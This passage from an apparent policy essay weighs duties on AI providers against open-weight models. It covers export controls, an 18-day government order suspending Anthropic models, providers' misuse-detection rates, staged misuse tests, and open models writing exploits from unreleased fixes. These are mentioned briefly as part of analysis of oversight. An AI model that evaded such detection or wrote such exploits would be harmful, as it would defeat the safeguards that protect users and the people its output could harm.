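According to Ansari, Gomes instead argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that restricting access to open models without also governing the hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Ansari agrees that oversight by the large platforms is necessary but insufficient, and that controlling the chips is the only fallback for a model on a private machine. Such control could eventually raise *p* for rented and privately owned hardware, but any new mechanism built into the hardware would not reach most of the chips already sold.

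Another chokepoint comes before release. Only a few developers publish open-weight models near the frontier, and each has complete control of its model until it publishes the weights. Most of these developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government has the most direct authority over them. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that China requires a security assessment before any public-facing AI service starts, and that developers had filed more than 700 large models under the scheme by the end of 2025. If China extended those assessments to the release of weights and to dangerous capabilities, it could do more about the least observed route than any American rule for cloud companies.

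The United States' options are less direct. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes an argument in Silicon Valley over banning Chinese open models. The US Treasury secretary said in July that he was considering sanctions on Moonshot. A ban would probably stop large American companies from hosting the models, but it would not remove copies from private servers. It could also push some users from hosts that can read their prompts to chips that nobody monitors.

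Alexander's argument assumes that open models are already capable enough to cause the harms in question and that developers will keep releasing better ones. The first assumption is clearly true for persuasion and fraud. It may soon be true for long attacks on well-defended networks, given how quickly closed models went from failing AISI's hardest test to passing it.

### The objection from concentrated power

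An order in June 2026 showed how much power a chokepoint can give the US government. The Commerce Department sent it to Anthropic three days after the company launched Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

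Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the concern was a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, which had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the government had not published the order either. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

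Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export law because it applied to the use of a model. It was the government's second action against Anthropic that year. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). With a single letter, the government cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

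Companies could also gain too much power. Gomes warns that if one vendor or country owns the technology used to enforce the rules, the leading firms can become entrenched and everyone else dependent on them. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that compute suppliers were using their position for political ends, but thought the suppliers might in future. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that the dispute over AI policy is largely about who may build, copy and distribute the technology, and who decides when doing so is a security threat.

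Supporters of oversight can reply that the government already has this power. The Commerce Department used export law and needed no system for monitoring inference. Refusing to give providers new duties would leave the department with the same power and no better rules for using it. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

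New duties, such as identity checks, could still make the power easier to abuse. If Anthropic had verified every user's nationality, it might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans in June, making the order less disruptive. But a later government could then more easily have cut off one nationality, or one group of critics, without anyone else noticing.

Gomes proposes recording every enforcement action in a log that independent auditors can inspect and nobody can secretly alter. Gomes also proposes requiring governments to renew the rules periodically. Open technical standards would make it harder for one vendor to control the system. A law could also have providers keep records and close individual accounts, but require a court order or a published finding before a whole model could be withdrawn. These limits would slow the response to an emergency, so the law would need an emergency power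 that lapsed quickly unless a court confirmed it.

Heavy use of a chokepoint can also weaken it. The day after the June order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they would control their own fate. If a tenth of all high-stakes inference moved from providers that keep logs to rented chips, coverage of all capable models would fall from 54% to 46.5%, undoing three quarters of the gain from the new duty in the earlier example.

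Concentrated power is a decisive objection to the duties only if legal limits on the government and the providers would fail in practice. That is a reasonable assumption where courts and auditors are weak, and the safest duties there are the ones that create the fewest records about individuals. If courts and auditors are strong, the objection is a better reason to limit the duties than to have none.

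### What a few months are worth

For someone who chooses the least observed route, oversight of the closed models works only until an open model can do the same task. With a lag of *L* months, average coverage over the first *T* months after a dangerous capability appears is:

$$\frac{50\% \times L + 5\% \times (T-L)}{T}$$

Over the first year, a four-month lag gives 20% and a seven-month lag gives 31%, so each extra month adds less than 4 points. Over two years, the figures fall to 12.5% and 18%. The lag therefore does little to catch determined attackers.

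The delay is more useful as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the safeguards. Six months is enough for a large software company, which can use the newest model to find and fix flaws in its own code in a month or two. A hospital that depends on old equipment may need years, because it has to buy replacements or wait for the manufacturer. Six months is nearly useless to the hospital unless the manufacturer does the work.

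Publishing a fix can create a new problem, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 built its Firefox exploits from fixes that had not yet reached users. For flaws of this kind, the relevant delay is between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. A longer lag between closed and open models would help only while no open model could write the exploit, and at least one now can.

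The window is also shorter than the lag if defenders can't use the model. The June order was in force for 18 days, about 15% of a four-month lag. Early access would lengthen the window. An executive order of 2 June lets American developers submit new models for a voluntary 30-day cyber review before release. If selected defenders could use a model during that review, a four-month window would become five.

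Current open models can already write convincing messages for fraud, so the lag no longer gives defenders time to prepare for that. Defences against biological weapons, such as new vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment, generally take much longer than six months to build. A lag of a few months is therefore useful mainly in cybersecurity, and mainly for organisations that can change their systems quickly.

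The window shows no clear sign of closing. AISI measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, but Epoch AI's October estimate was 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. These changes are small enough to depend on which model came out last.

### Keeping the judgement current

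On these assumptions, duties on a few providers are worth having, but they can't be the main protection against determined actors. New figures could overturn either conclusion. The thresholds in the table are matters of choice, and a regulator should set its own before seeing the next results.

| Figure | Position in late 2026 | Recheck | Change that would alter the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber lag of open models | 6 to 7 months | Every quarter and after major releases | Under 2 months: duties buy little time. Over 18 months: they protect much more |
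| Lag on biological tasks | No regular estimate | Every quarter | The same |
| Hardware for the best open model | One eight-chip server | After major releases | A consumer card is enough: records of rented chips lose most of their value |
| Providers' detection rate (*p*) | Not measured | Every six months | Under 40% with logs: improve detection before adding duties |
| Closed-model use without logs or through resellers | Not published | Every year | Over half |
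| High-stakes inference on private chips | 15% assumed | Every year | Over 40% |
| Government powers to cut off models | One order, ended after 18 days | After each use | Repeated use without published reasons or review by a court |

The detection rate, *p*, is the most valuable number to measure, since every coverage figure depends on it. A regulator could authorise testers to open ordinary accounts and stage misuse without warning the staff who review alerts. If a provider stopped 24 of 30 attempts, the estimate of *p* would be 80%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 60% to 90%. Tests should separate skilled from unskilled users. If skilled users halved *p* on both closed-model routes, coverage of the newest models would be 36% instead of 72.5%.

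Some popular figures matter less to this judgement. Epoch AI reported that the price of renting GPUs had risen by about 30% by May 2026, but a small company could still afford an eight-chip server even if the price doubled. The share of the world's compute that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic isn't decisive either. If it reached 80% of the 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025, the remaining 20% would still be equivalent to 160,000 servers that could each run Kimi K3.

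After each update, the regulator should work out the scenario for the least observed route first, because a change there can make the averages irrelevant. It should also wait for two independent tests to agree before changing the rules, since one strong release can shorten the measured lag for a few weeks. A confirmed lag of under two months on both cyber and biological tasks would be enough to defeat the case for relying on closed-model providers to gain time. The case for treating those providers as insufficient would fail only if the leading developers stopped releasing open weights and the lag grew beyond 18 months, or if working chip controls raised *p* above half on every private route.
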